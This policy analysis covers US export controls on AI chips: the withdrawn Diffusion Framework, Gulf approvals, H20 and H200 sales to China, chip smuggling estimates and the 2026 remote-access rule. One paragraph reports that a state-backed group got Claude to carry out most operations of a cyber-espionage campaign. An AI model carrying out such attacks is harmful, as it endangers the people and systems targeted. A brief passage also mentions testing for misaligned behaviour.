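An approved company could not train a model above 10^26 operations in a middle-group country without permission. It had to report twice a year how many advanced chips it had and where they were. Its data centres had to meet the US government's standard for its most sensitive unclassified cloud data, and an outside assessor had to check them every year. Server rooms could not have windows. The company had to vet staff who could enter alone, plan for an attempt to seize the chips, and have either a roving guard patrol or an alarm system with a 15-minute response time.

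The conditions for storing advanced weights addressed theft over a network. Companies had to keep the weights on machines that no other organisation used and limit how fast data could leave them. If a connection was fast enough to copy out the weights within six months, users could reach the model only through a narrow interface that the company had reviewed. For one terabyte of weights, this restriction would apply to any connection faster than about 63 kilobytes per second, which is far slower than an ordinary home connection.

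The export control on weights covered closed models (those whose developers do not publish the weights) trained with at least 10^26 operations. Applications for licences to export these weights outside the favoured group faced a presumption of denial. Companies based in the favoured group could still store their own weights in a middle-group country if they met the security conditions. BIS also claimed authority over models trained abroad on chips subject to US export law. People outside the restricted countries could keep using American models over the internet, because the Framework put no new limits on that.

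BIS exempted published weights and the weights of closed models no more capable than the best published model, since a thief would gain little by stealing them. The threshold could therefore rise as open models improved, but it could not fall as training became more efficient. If training efficiency improved fourfold a year, as Amodei described, a developer in early 2027 could match a 10^26-operation model from early 2025 with about 6 × 10^24 operations. The new model's weights would not be controlled, even if their theft were just as dangerous.

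### What a safety regulator would have kept

Officials had justified the earlier controls by pointing to what China might do with AI. The Framework still gave most space to weapons, cyberattacks and surveillance, but the Bureau of Industry and Security also hoped that slower diffusion would allow "a fuller understanding of the risks posed by each generation of AI models". The Bureau expected developers to produce safeguards before the largest clusters and best weights spread around the world. It also quoted a memorandum by President Biden warning that AI could cause harm no one intended. These reasons are much closer to the safety motive than anything in the 2022 rule.

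Safety alone would have justified protecting model weights, since nobody can recall a stolen copy. The chip reports would also have been useful for safety, because governments cannot agree to limit large training runs without knowing where such runs are possible. But the reports would have been incomplete. American cloud companies seeking worldwide approval would have had to report their domestic chips too, but the Framework did not require reports from developers that built only in the United States. President Trump soon revoked the 2023 executive order that had imposed a similar requirement on them.

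Other parts of the framework are hard to explain by safety. American companies with worldwide approval had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States, which mainly protected the American lead and investment at home. The framework also divided the EU, although a data centre in Warsaw is no easier to rob than one in Berlin if both meet the security conditions. BIS may have trusted German customs officers more than Polish ones, but its second test, whether a country's companies would serve shared interests, is about alliances.

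The Framework also placed no limit on what American companies could train at home, and did not make approval depend on whether a developer had tested its models for dangerous behaviour. Its export limits would have kept frontier training in fewer places for about a year, but did not require anyone to spend that year on safety work. American developers would probably have bought many of the chips that middle-group buyers could not import.

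### Why the Trump administration withdrew it

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gives two reasons for rescinding the Framework: its requirements "would have stifled American innovation" and burdened companies with regulation, and it would have damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffery Kessler, the bureau's head, called the Biden policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and promised to share American technology with trusted countries while denying it to adversaries.

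The repeal also removed the weight control and the security conditions, though the announcement included no argument that they were too weak, too strict or unnecessary. On the same day, BIS issued guidance on the risks of using Huawei's AI chips, on letting Chinese developers train models with American chips, and on preventing diversion. The administration was therefore still willing to restrict China but objected to restricting everyone else.

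Its reasons matched the complaints of the Framework's opponents. Nvidia argued that the limits would make American companies lose their place in foreign markets. Oracle, which rents out computing power and was expanding abroad, warned that customers would turn to Chinese suppliers. The European Commission protested that the EU was a good customer and no threat to American security. The Gulf states had the money and energy for enormous data centres but needed American chips to fill them.

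BIS planned to publish a formal repeal and then a replacement, but the Framework had lost its force as soon as Kessler told his enforcement staff to ignore it. The official record of the rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) shows 67 public comments and an agenda entry for "rescinding" it.

### Chips for the Gulf

On 15 May 2025, the day companies would have had to start complying, President Trump was in Abu Dhabi to meet the UAE's president. The two governments announced a data-centre campus with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. Press reports at the time described a preliminary understanding that the UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with about a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies operating there. Saudi Arabia had just set up a state-backed AI company, Humain, which announced large purchases from Nvidia and AMD during Trump's trip.

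The first large approvals were smaller. In November 2025, the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. A GB300 is more than twice as powerful as an H100, so either purchase would have exceeded the Framework's basic allowance for a whole country, but it was roughly what the Framework would have let a single approved company install by then. At this stage, the Trump administration differed from Biden's less in the quantities it allowed than in negotiating limits and conditions with each buyer instead of publishing them for everyone.

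In July 2026 the administration went much further for the UAE. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the UAE government and approved companies no longer need licences for advanced chips. The approved companies include G42, its subsidiary Core42, and American firms operating in the country, such as Amazon, Apple and xAI. *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026) reports that G42 can now buy unlimited chips but must become an American company within nine months, and that critics fear Chinese customers could end up renting the computing power. American ownership would give Washington more authority over G42, but would not by itself reveal who was using the chips.

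The Commerce Department's stated reasons had little to do with AI. Freifeld reports that it cited the UAE's help during the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that year, its rank as the largest US trading partner in the Middle East, and its investments of more than $1 trillion in the United States. BIS also promised to look favourably on applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX had made a $2 billion investment using a digital currency issued by a company linked to the Trump family. Senator Elizabeth Warren condemned the decision and called for the commerce secretary to testify about possible risks to national security.

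The campus is still mostly a plan. *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (EconoTimes, October 2026) reported that the first 200 megawatts of a one-gigawatt cluster, Stargate UAE, should start running before the end of the year. At the power use of H100 machines given earlier, and ignoring cooling, 200 megawatts could run about 157,000 H100s, three times the Framework's basic allowance, and five gigawatts could run almost four million. In November, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) described both the Abu Dhabi campus and Saudi Arabia's data-centre plans as a huge bet on Nvidia that turmoil at the company threatened to complicate.

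### Selling the whole system

The Framework rationed American technology abroad. In July 2025, two months after withdrawing the Framework, the administration ordered a programme to promote that technology there. Groups of companies assemble complete packages of chips, data-centre equipment, models and applications, and the government helps to sell them. The International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026) describes a new centre that will be the main national gateway for these exports. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the Commerce Department's new name for AI.

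The department had received 78 applications by July 2026, three times what it had expected, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). Officials also warned that they were short of staff. In November they chose a first group of 33 consortia, including one with the software company Salesforce. Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, reports that members get priority when the government reviews their exports. Companies could not apply for support with particular foreign deals until 30 November, according to the Chinese newswire 财联社 in *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026).

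Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argue that the government should use the programme as a tool of economic statecraft but risks approving deals that companies would have made anyway. For safety, the contents of the packages matter more. If a package places an advanced model's weights in a foreign data centre, the buyer's security matters even more than in a sale of chips alone. The Framework had set detailed requirements for that case.

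### Could another design have survived?

The AI Diffusion Framework came closer than any other rule to allocating compute worldwide. BIS issued it in the last week of one administration and left compliance to the next. An earlier start would have helped a little, because by 2025 some companies would have had approved data centres and a reason to defend the system that had approved them. But BIS had acted under a law that let it skip the usual public consultation, and Congress never voted on the Framework, so the next administration could stop it just as easily. Only a statute would have been much harder to undo, and a bill that limited sales to well over a hundred countries would have faced the same opponents in Congress.

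BIS could have answered the diplomatic complaint by dropping the country groups for everyone except the embargoed states and applying one set of security and reporting conditions to any cluster above a certain size. Poland would then have had no grievance about being treated worse than Germany. But Nvidia and Oracle would still have objected, and Germany, Japan and other favoured countries would have faced requirements that the Framework spared them.

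BIS could also have issued the control on model weights and the security conditions as a separate rule, without limits on quantity. This version had the best chance of surviving, because it would have blocked few chip sales and the Trump administration attached its own security and reporting requirements to the Gulf approvals of November 2025. It would also have kept most of what was valuable for safety. But it would no longer have allocated compute, because any buyer that met the security conditions could have bought as many chips as it liked.

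The limits themselves might have lasted longer if Washington had run the licensing system jointly with Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan, which are all essential to the chip supply chain. The countries the Framework favoured gained little from it that they did not already have, so they had no strong reason to defend it. An American president would have found a joint system more awkward to abandon, though he could still have approved Nvidia's exports under American law.

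The UAE's treatment in 2026 suggests that even this would not have lasted long. The country won unlimited access to chips through military help, trade and investment, none of which makes a data centre safer. A government that uses chips to reward allies will keep finding allies it wants to give more to, but a worldwide limit has to apply to allies too.

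## Selling H20 and H200 chips to China

When Jeffrey Kessler withdrew the Diffusion Framework in May 2025, he promised to keep American AI technology from adversaries. Two months later, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H20, which his administration had blocked in April. By January 2026, BIS was considering licences for the H200, which is nearly seven times as fast.

### From a ban to a 25% charge

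Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within the export limits of October 2023, but in April 2025 the US government told the company it needed a licence to sell the chip in China. Nvidia told investors that the order also covered any chip matching the H20's memory speed or its connections to other chips, and that officials feared the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

The Washington Examiner's *Supercharging China’s AI capabilities would be a mistake* (2025), an opinion essay by Jeff Smith and Bryan Burack of the conservative Heritage Foundation, describes how Nvidia got the ban lifted. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, made his case to Trump in Florida and again at the White House in July, when Trump changed his mind. The Commerce Department was slow to issue the licences, so Huang went back to Trump, who agreed in August to speed them up in return for 15% of the revenue from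 H20 sales in China.

The next deal covered better chips. According to JD Supra, a legal news site, Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 and AMD its MI325X to China if the government received a 25% cut. Nvidia could still not sell its newer Blackwell chips there. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government charged a 25% tariff when the chips entered the United States on their way from Taiwan to China.

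The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a speed score below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. An exporter had to certify that:

- its total shipments of the chip to China would not exceed half of what it had shipped to American customers;
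- the sale would delay no American order and take no factory capacity from chips for American users;
- the buyer would screen its customers, and the exporter would list remote users from China and several other countries;
- an independent laboratory in the United States would test chips from every shipment.

Testing in the United States also meant that every chip passed through American customs, where the tariff was due. The rule helped only buyers inside China. A Chinese company that wanted H200s for a data centre in Malaysia still faced a presumption of denial, so it could now get a licence more easily for a data centre in China.

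By May 2026, the US government had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Each could buy up to about 100,000 chips, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). But in July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) still described deliveries as negligible. The first chips arrived in August, but Nvidia still forecast no data-centre revenue from China, according to *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (Stan, 2026).

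Sales then rose briefly. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, puts revenue from these chips at $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October. If the tariff applied to the full price, the government collected about $600 million. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping the chips and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Huang had resigned the week before amid a personal scandal. In December, AEI's *The Biggest Casualty of the Nvidia Scandal Is China* (2026) raised the possibility that he would return and bring back his support for sales to China.

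### What the chips can do

Training depends mainly on how fast a chip does arithmetic. Running a model depends more on how fast the chip reads its memory, because it has to read the model's weights again for each new word or part of a word. The table uses the manufacturers' published speeds. Its third column gives the time 50,000 chips would need for a training run of 10^26 operations at 40% of top speed. The last column shows how many times per second one chip can read 70 gigabytes of weights, which is roughly how many words per second it can write for a single user.

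| Chip | Speed score | Memory speed (GB/s) | Days for a 10^26 run | Reads of 70 GB per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,400 | 4,000 | 391 | 57 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | 59 | 69 |
| MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | 44 | 86 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 8,000 | 26 | 114 |

The H20 has about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed but 83% of its memory speed, so it serves users well but is poor for training a frontier model. The move from the H20 to the H200 therefore mattered far more for training than for serving users. BIS set its January limits just above the MI325X, which excluded the B200 on both arithmetic and memory speed.

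The distinction between training and use is less sharp than it appears in the table. A chip that serves many users at once can share each reading of the weights among them, so arithmetic speed matters for use as well as for training. Developers also train models by having them attempt millions of problems and rewarding good answers. Much of that work is running the model, and a large stock of H20s would help with that part.

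AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), another Reuters report, states that several major Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s by early November. Under the table's assumptions, 10,000 chips would take almost ten months to complete a run of 10^26 operations. A company that received all 100,000 chips on its licence could complete the same run in 29 days.

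Two unnamed sources told Reuters that another 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, which is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Revenue of $2.4 billion would come to only $4,000 per chip. At a more realistic price of $30,000, it would pay for about 80,000 chips. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the chips as sold, or the sources overstated the stock.

Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, told senators that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best. If he had a chip like the B200 in mind, one H200 would match about 1.75 of China's best chips. Huawei will reportedly make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in a year, according to Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*. On the lower estimate, 80,000 H200s, the sales added the equivalent of 140,000 Chinese chips, or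 about a fifth of Huawei's yearly output. On the higher estimate, 600,000 H200s, they added the equivalent of about a million, considerably more than Huawei makes in a year.

The effect on the American lead depends on how many chips the buyer already has. Suppose a Chinese developer owns the equivalent of 25,000 H100s, which do arithmetic as fast as H200s, and training methods improve fourfold a year. Another 10,000 H200s would raise its compute by 40% and let it reach a given capability about three months sooner. Another 100,000 would multiply its compute by five and bring that forward by about fourteen months. These figures are upper estimates, since they assume that only a shortage of chips holds the company back. That assumption is more plausible for China than for most countries because, according to Chhabra's testimony, China has plenty of engineers and in 2024 added more than ten times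 as much generating capacity as the United States.

### Revenue, magnets and dependence

Trump's explanation was mainly economic. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes him as promising to support American jobs and manufacturing and benefit taxpayers. In a Bureau of Industry and Security press release, Kessler argued that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Another law firm's analysis, JD Supra's *A Mixed Bag of Chips*, lists profit from sales to China among the policy's aims. Officials were pursuing a trade policy and used security to limit how far it went. The rule cites national security, but its conditions mostly protect American customers' priority for chips.

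The sales were also part of trade talks with China. In July 2025, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked the return of the H20 to an agreement on magnets made from rare earths, a group of metals that China mostly controls. The H200 decision followed a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping later that year. Chhabra, who heads national security work at Anthropic, called this kind of exchange a trap, in which the United States would supply its most advanced technology and Chinese officials would license basic materials only until China could make the technology itself. If China later stopped licensing magnets, the United States could not take back the chips it had delivered.

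Huang mainly argued that selling chips to China keeps its developers dependent on Nvidia. Developers who use Nvidia chips write their programs with CUDA, Nvidia's software, and moving those programs to another company's chips takes time and money. As long as they can buy from Nvidia, most will not switch. Huawei then loses the customers whose money and complaints would help it improve, and the United States keeps both the revenue and some influence over Chinese AI. In July 2025, Lutnick spoke more crudely of getting Chinese developers addicted to American technology. Huang went further in April 2026, telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market would be a disservice to the United States, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

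Critics disputed the dependence argument. In an article, CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, called Nvidia's chips "less of an addiction than a gateway drug". It noted that some American AI companies had moved work away from Nvidia without political pressure, and expected Chinese companies, which were under such pressure, to do the same. In a letter to the Wall Street Journal, FDD (2025), another think tank, warned that authorised sales would replace small, irregular lots of smuggled chips with reliable systems supported by Nvidia. It argued that Chinese engineers would learn from these systems, and that Beijing could end the arrangement once they had learned enough.

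Other critics doubted that the Chinese government would let dependence develop. The Washington Examiner essay notes that China has spent more than $150 billion on its chip industry since 2014 and argues that it is absurd to expect Xi to slow that effort because Nvidia is selling again. Chhabra argued that the only addiction the Chinese leadership would accept was other countries' addiction to Chinese products. In *US-China: You Can't Addict Someone Who Wants Their Own Lab*, a post for the American Enterprise Institute, the economist Scissors (2026) accuses Huang and others of failing to grasp that Xi intends to make China less dependent on the world, and of wilfully ignoring how far he has already succeeded.

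The argument also depends on two conditions that conflict: Chinese companies must trust the supply of American chips enough to build on them, and Washington must be able to threaten that supply to gain influence. Washington blocked H20 sales to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, which gave Chinese planners good reason to keep paying for an alternative.

In the best-known reply to the H200 decision, Amodei compared the sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" at Davos in January 2026 (Bloomberg, *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’*, 2026). The comparison conveys how much he thinks is at stake, but unlike a nuclear weapon, the same H200 can train a model for cyberattacks or recommend videos. In *Wait, Why Exactly Is It So Bad to Sell AI Chips*, Wilkins (2026) complains that politicians seldom explain the danger and use "national security"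 to cover the defence of American economic power.

Chhabra gave a more specific example in his testimony, a cyber-espionage campaign in September 2025. According to Anthropic, a group backed by the Chinese state got Claude to carry out 80 to 90% of the operations by itself. The case is good evidence that capable AI helps attackers but little evidence about chip sales, because the attackers used an American model running on American computers.

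Chhabra argued mostly on security grounds. He wanted the United States and its allies to keep "as large of a lead as possible", a phrase Jake Sullivan had used in 2022, and warned of a world shaped by authoritarian AI. He only briefly addressed the danger that a developer might lose control of its own system, when he recommended voluntary standards and noted that leading Chinese companies rarely publish tests for misaligned behaviour (a model's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend). Anthropic also has a commercial interest in blocking the sales, because it competes with Chinese developers and with every other AI company for scarce chips.

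### How Beijing treated the purchases

China began refusing the chips before Nvidia stopped shipping them. In 2025 it barred its companies from buying the H20 and another chip made for the Chinese market. According to the Washington Examiner essay, Beijing remained open to buying the B30A, a stronger Blackwell chip that Nvidia was then designing for China. The essay took this to mean that the Chinese government was refusing only chips that its own industry could nearly match and waiting for better ones.

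Beijing let in only a few H200s, even though the chip was much better than anything Chinese factories could make in quantity. In January 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) cited a statement by David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, that China was rejecting the chip. In July, Chinese officials told companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers for training but should use Chinese processors to run their models. AsiaOne reports that total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips.

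When deliveries began in August, China issued its own import licences case by case. Most of the chips that the United States allowed each company to buy had to stay outside the mainland. According to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, that meant keeping them in Hong Kong, which does not have enough electricity to run them. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather create demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better hardware from Nvidia.

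Chinese companies, unlike their government, wanted Nvidia's chips. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Reuters also reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million units of a weaker Nvidia card that needed no special permission, for over $35 billion. DeepSeek had good reason to prefer Nvidia, because it had delayed a model after persistent technical trouble training it on Chinese chips.

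The dependence argument is therefore partly right. Chinese developers do depend on Nvidia, and the Chinese government evidently believed that unlimited H200s would hurt its own chipmakers, since it otherwise had little reason to keep them out. But Huang's plan needed the government to let its companies become more dependent. Beijing instead accepted American chips for training, where Chinese chips were weakest, and reserved running models for Chinese suppliers. The United States gained little influence over Chinese AI, and the chips that got through went mostly to the work that advances the frontier.

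### What a safety motive recommends

The cases for and against selling both depend on the size of the American lead and the hostility between the two countries. Large sales would clearly shorten the lead. On the figures above, a full licence could have saved one Chinese company more than a year, which is longer than the six months Amodei hoped a leading country might spend on safety. The 10,000 chips that several companies received would have saved each of them about three months, and Beijing was mostly responsible for that limit.

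It is harder to show that sales calm the rivalry. A country that can buy what it needs has less reason to believe that the United States wants to hold it back, and its companies have more reason to stay on good terms with American suppliers. In the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a sale that cut the lead by 10% would do more good than harm if it cut enmity by more than 10%. But the H200 offer was hard to see as a gesture of goodwill, because it came with a 25% charge, a guarantee that American customers would be served first, and a written aim of keeping China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. Trump and Xi continued to meet in 2026, but they had many other reasons to do so.

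Sales might also slow China's chip industry by taking its customers. The effect would probably be small at first, because Chinese chipmakers cannot make enough chips for the customers they already have. Their older tools make production slow and wasteful, and an extra order from Alibaba would not get them better ones. Lost revenue would matter more over ten years, as companies decide how much to invest in factories and software. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, likewise finds that the case for controls depends on whether AI transforms the world within two or three years or takes ten or more.

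This gives someone who expects dangerous AI soon a strong reason to oppose large H200 sales, and the security motive also supports opposing them. But the safety and security motives differ on what should happen to the chips that China does not get. In 2025 Huang described his company's products as sold out, so a chip withheld from Alibaba would very likely have gone to an American developer. The January rule made American buyers' priority official by protecting them from any delay, regardless of what they were building or how carefully.

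A safety regulator would also have attached different conditions to the sales. The January rule required laboratories to test the chips, but not the models that Chinese companies would train on them. Washington used its bargaining position to ask for money. For a shipment of 100,000 H200s, it could have asked the buyer to report any training run above 10^26 operations, test the resulting model for dangerous abilities, publish the results, and protect the model's weights against theft. Chinese companies might have refused, but prices on the unofficial market show that they badly wanted the chips.

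A regulator might also have preferred to sell the H20. A Chinese company could use it to serve many customers but would need more than six times as many H20s as H200s for the same training run. The July 2025 reversal, which critics attacked as the start of a retreat, was much easier to defend on safety grounds than the December decision.

### A control the president can sell

The US government changed its policy on these chips five times between April 2025 and January 2026. It required a licence for the H20, dropped its opposition to sales, added a charge, extended the offer to the H200 and then rewrote the rule. Congress voted on none of these steps. The same law let BIS issue the January rule, and the Biden administration issue the Diffusion Framework, without public notice or comment. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that Senator Charles Schumer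 accused Trump of being the first president to have "negotiated away our export controls". The White House replied that it ran the strictest export controls in modern history. Both descriptions are partly true, since the administration kept Blackwell chips from China but sold access to the previous generation.

Such changes do more damage to a safety plan than to a trade policy, because the effects of selling last longer than the effects of refusing. A chip keeps working for years after the government regrets licensing its sale, whereas a mistaken tariff stops doing harm soon after the government repeals it. If the controls lapse for one year in four, a buyer with enough money can use that year to stock up for the other three, as Chinese companies did with the A800 and H800. Similarly, the chips now in Hong Kong, however many there are, have already left the United States, and Beijing can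 let them into the mainland at any time, whatever Nvidia or BIS decides next.

The revenue share adds another difficulty, because the government now gives up a 25% share of the revenue when it refuses a licence. Before August 2025, a refusal cost it nothing directly. The roughly $600 million from one quarter is small for the US Treasury, but a future president who wants to stop the sales for safety reasons will have to justify losing government income as well as exports.

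A safety plan can include controls that governments can relax, because an agreement with China on dangerous AI would itself be a trade, and access to chips is one of the few things the United States has that China wants. But the offer is worth much less if Washington has already exchanged the same chips for magnets and tariff revenue. A threat to withhold them is also weak when China has seen an executive's White House visits end a ban within three months. Congress could make the limits harder to bargain away by writing them into law, and several senators were trying to do so by the autumn of 2026. A law could specify which chips China may not have, but Congress would still decide whether safety was among the reasons for relaxing it.

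## Smuggled and rented chips, and plans to track them

American officials licensed the H200 sales one buyer at a time, but Chinese companies could also get advanced chips by buying them from smugglers or renting them in data centres outside China. US rules generally allowed such rentals until November 2026. Smuggling and renting have both made Congress more interested in chips that can report their location.

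### How many chips smugglers have moved

The most detailed estimate comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI. Epoch estimates that smugglers had probably brought China computing power equal to 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, and is 90% confident that the figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The equivalent of 660,000 H100s would be about a third of all AI computing power in China.

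Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. The first method began with the public allegations of 2024 and 2025, which cover about 157,000 chips with the combined computing power of 282,000 H100s. Epoch AI lowered this number because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. The second adjustment has a far larger effect. Epoch AI assumed that journalists and investigators had found between 10% and 80% of the trade, with 25% as its middle guess, partly because studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud suggest similar rates. Without the first adjustment, the total would be equivalent to about 350,000 H100s at the highest detection rate and 2.8 million at the lowest.

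The other method starts from the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal and sellers advertise openly. In 2024 reporters found 70 to 100 distributors. Epoch AI multiplied 38 to 150 sellers by sales of roughly 200 to 12,000 chips each per year, then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. This method gave a middle estimate of 700,000 H100s, compared with 530,000 from the first.

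The two results are close but not independent, because some of the same chips probably appear in both. Other published estimates add less support than the same number of independent estimates would. CNAS researchers estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch AI took much of its market model from CNAS, and ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure to estimate 452,000 H100s through the end of 2025.

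Two cases account for about 90% of the computing power in the list of allegations. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that passed many of them on to China. In the indictment, prosecutors state explicitly that servers worth $510 million arrived there. The other case, Megaspeed, rests on weaker evidence.

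Trade records are a separate check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, though customs records from different countries often disagree for innocent reasons. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, searched for individual transactions and found far less: 50 shipments worth $13.4 million through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, and 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes bought over about six months. C4ADS counted only chips that documents mention explicitly, and considers its totals almost certainly too low.

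Epoch AI's figures imply that China had the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s from legal imports and its own factories. Smuggling the equivalent of another 660,000 would have raised its computing power by 55%. If training methods improve fourfold a year, that would let Chinese developers reach a given capability about four months sooner, or two to seven months sooner across the full range of estimates. A company that got most of its chips from smugglers would have gained more than this average. Since Anthropic described the American lead as "at least several months" in 2026, smuggling may have removed a large part of the lead that the controls were supposed to create.

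### Megaspeed and the limits of enforcement

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company founded in 2023. According to press reports that Epoch AI quotes, it had imported $4.6 billion of hardware containing at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025. Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China, but some could have been in storage or in buildings Nvidia never saw, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none went to China. C4ADS adds that Megaspeed has a complicated set of owners who may have links to China. The company denies wrongdoing.

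A joint statement from the Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026) gives the government's account. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to the company. BIS agents and Singaporean police then inspected a Megaspeed site and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation.

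BIS did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List until 23 November 2026 (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). It listed six other organisations in Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia at the same time. According to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026), BIS cited a "significant risk" that they were diverting chips or would do so, a lower standard than proof that they had.

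BIS can act faster than that by sending a supplier an "is informed" letter, which tells the supplier that it needs a licence to ship to a particular customer. *Jensen Huang admits some Nvidia chips ended up in China* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Nvidia's statement that it never received one about Megaspeed. Investigators may have kept quiet to avoid alerting a suspect, but that left Nvidia able to keep supplying a company the government already suspected.

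Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive in late November. At the start of a House committee interview on 1 December, he said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. According to the committee's senior Democrat, he accepted by the end of the day that some Nvidia chips had gone there. The committee's Republicans reported that he did not know, or could not recall, how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or what checks it had made on the company.

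On 3 December Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) notes that he had long denied this. He also told senators that Megaspeed had not wanted Nvidia to look at some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centres. Nvidia follows the export rules, he said, but cannot control where its chips go after a sale. His admission confirms that smuggling happens, but he gave no numbers that would help estimate how much.

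BIS has had few people and little money for this work. In 2024 a single officer handled its on-site checks across Southeast Asia and Australia. CNAS (2025) found that the bureau's enforcement budget had fallen in real terms even though its duties grew sharply after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The Justice Department statement lists 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration and reports an eighteenfold rise in penalties across all export cases. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes one network that moved at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s in about seven months before prosecutors broke it up. Prosecutions can deter others, but they usually come after the chips have arrived.

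### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can avoid smuggling by renting chips abroad, for example in Malaysia. Its engineers send data and programs over the internet and get back a trained model, and no chip crosses a border. Epoch AI left this computing power out of its estimates because US rules generally allowed such rentals.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted the practice with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under US arms embargoes. The requirement also applies when the customers are foreign subsidiaries of those companies. If a data centre takes on such customers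 after it has received the chips, its owner or operator needs a licence.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that "significant" means a combined speed score above 12 million, in one data centre or in several that work as a single system. About 760 H100s reach that limit. At 40% of their top speed, they would need almost eleven years for a training run of 10^26 operations, so the limit covers many customers who are far from training a frontier model.

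Data centres that already served Chinese customers at this scale must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face export restrictions. BIS decides applications case by case. It exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users, because it saw no comparable threat in them. To apply the exemption, a supplier has to find out what a customer's programs are for, which is much harder to check than where the customer is headquartered.

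The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final user is. American-owned companies there are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments. BIS said it chose these five countries because of the risk of diversion. The rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Framework, including its control on model weights.

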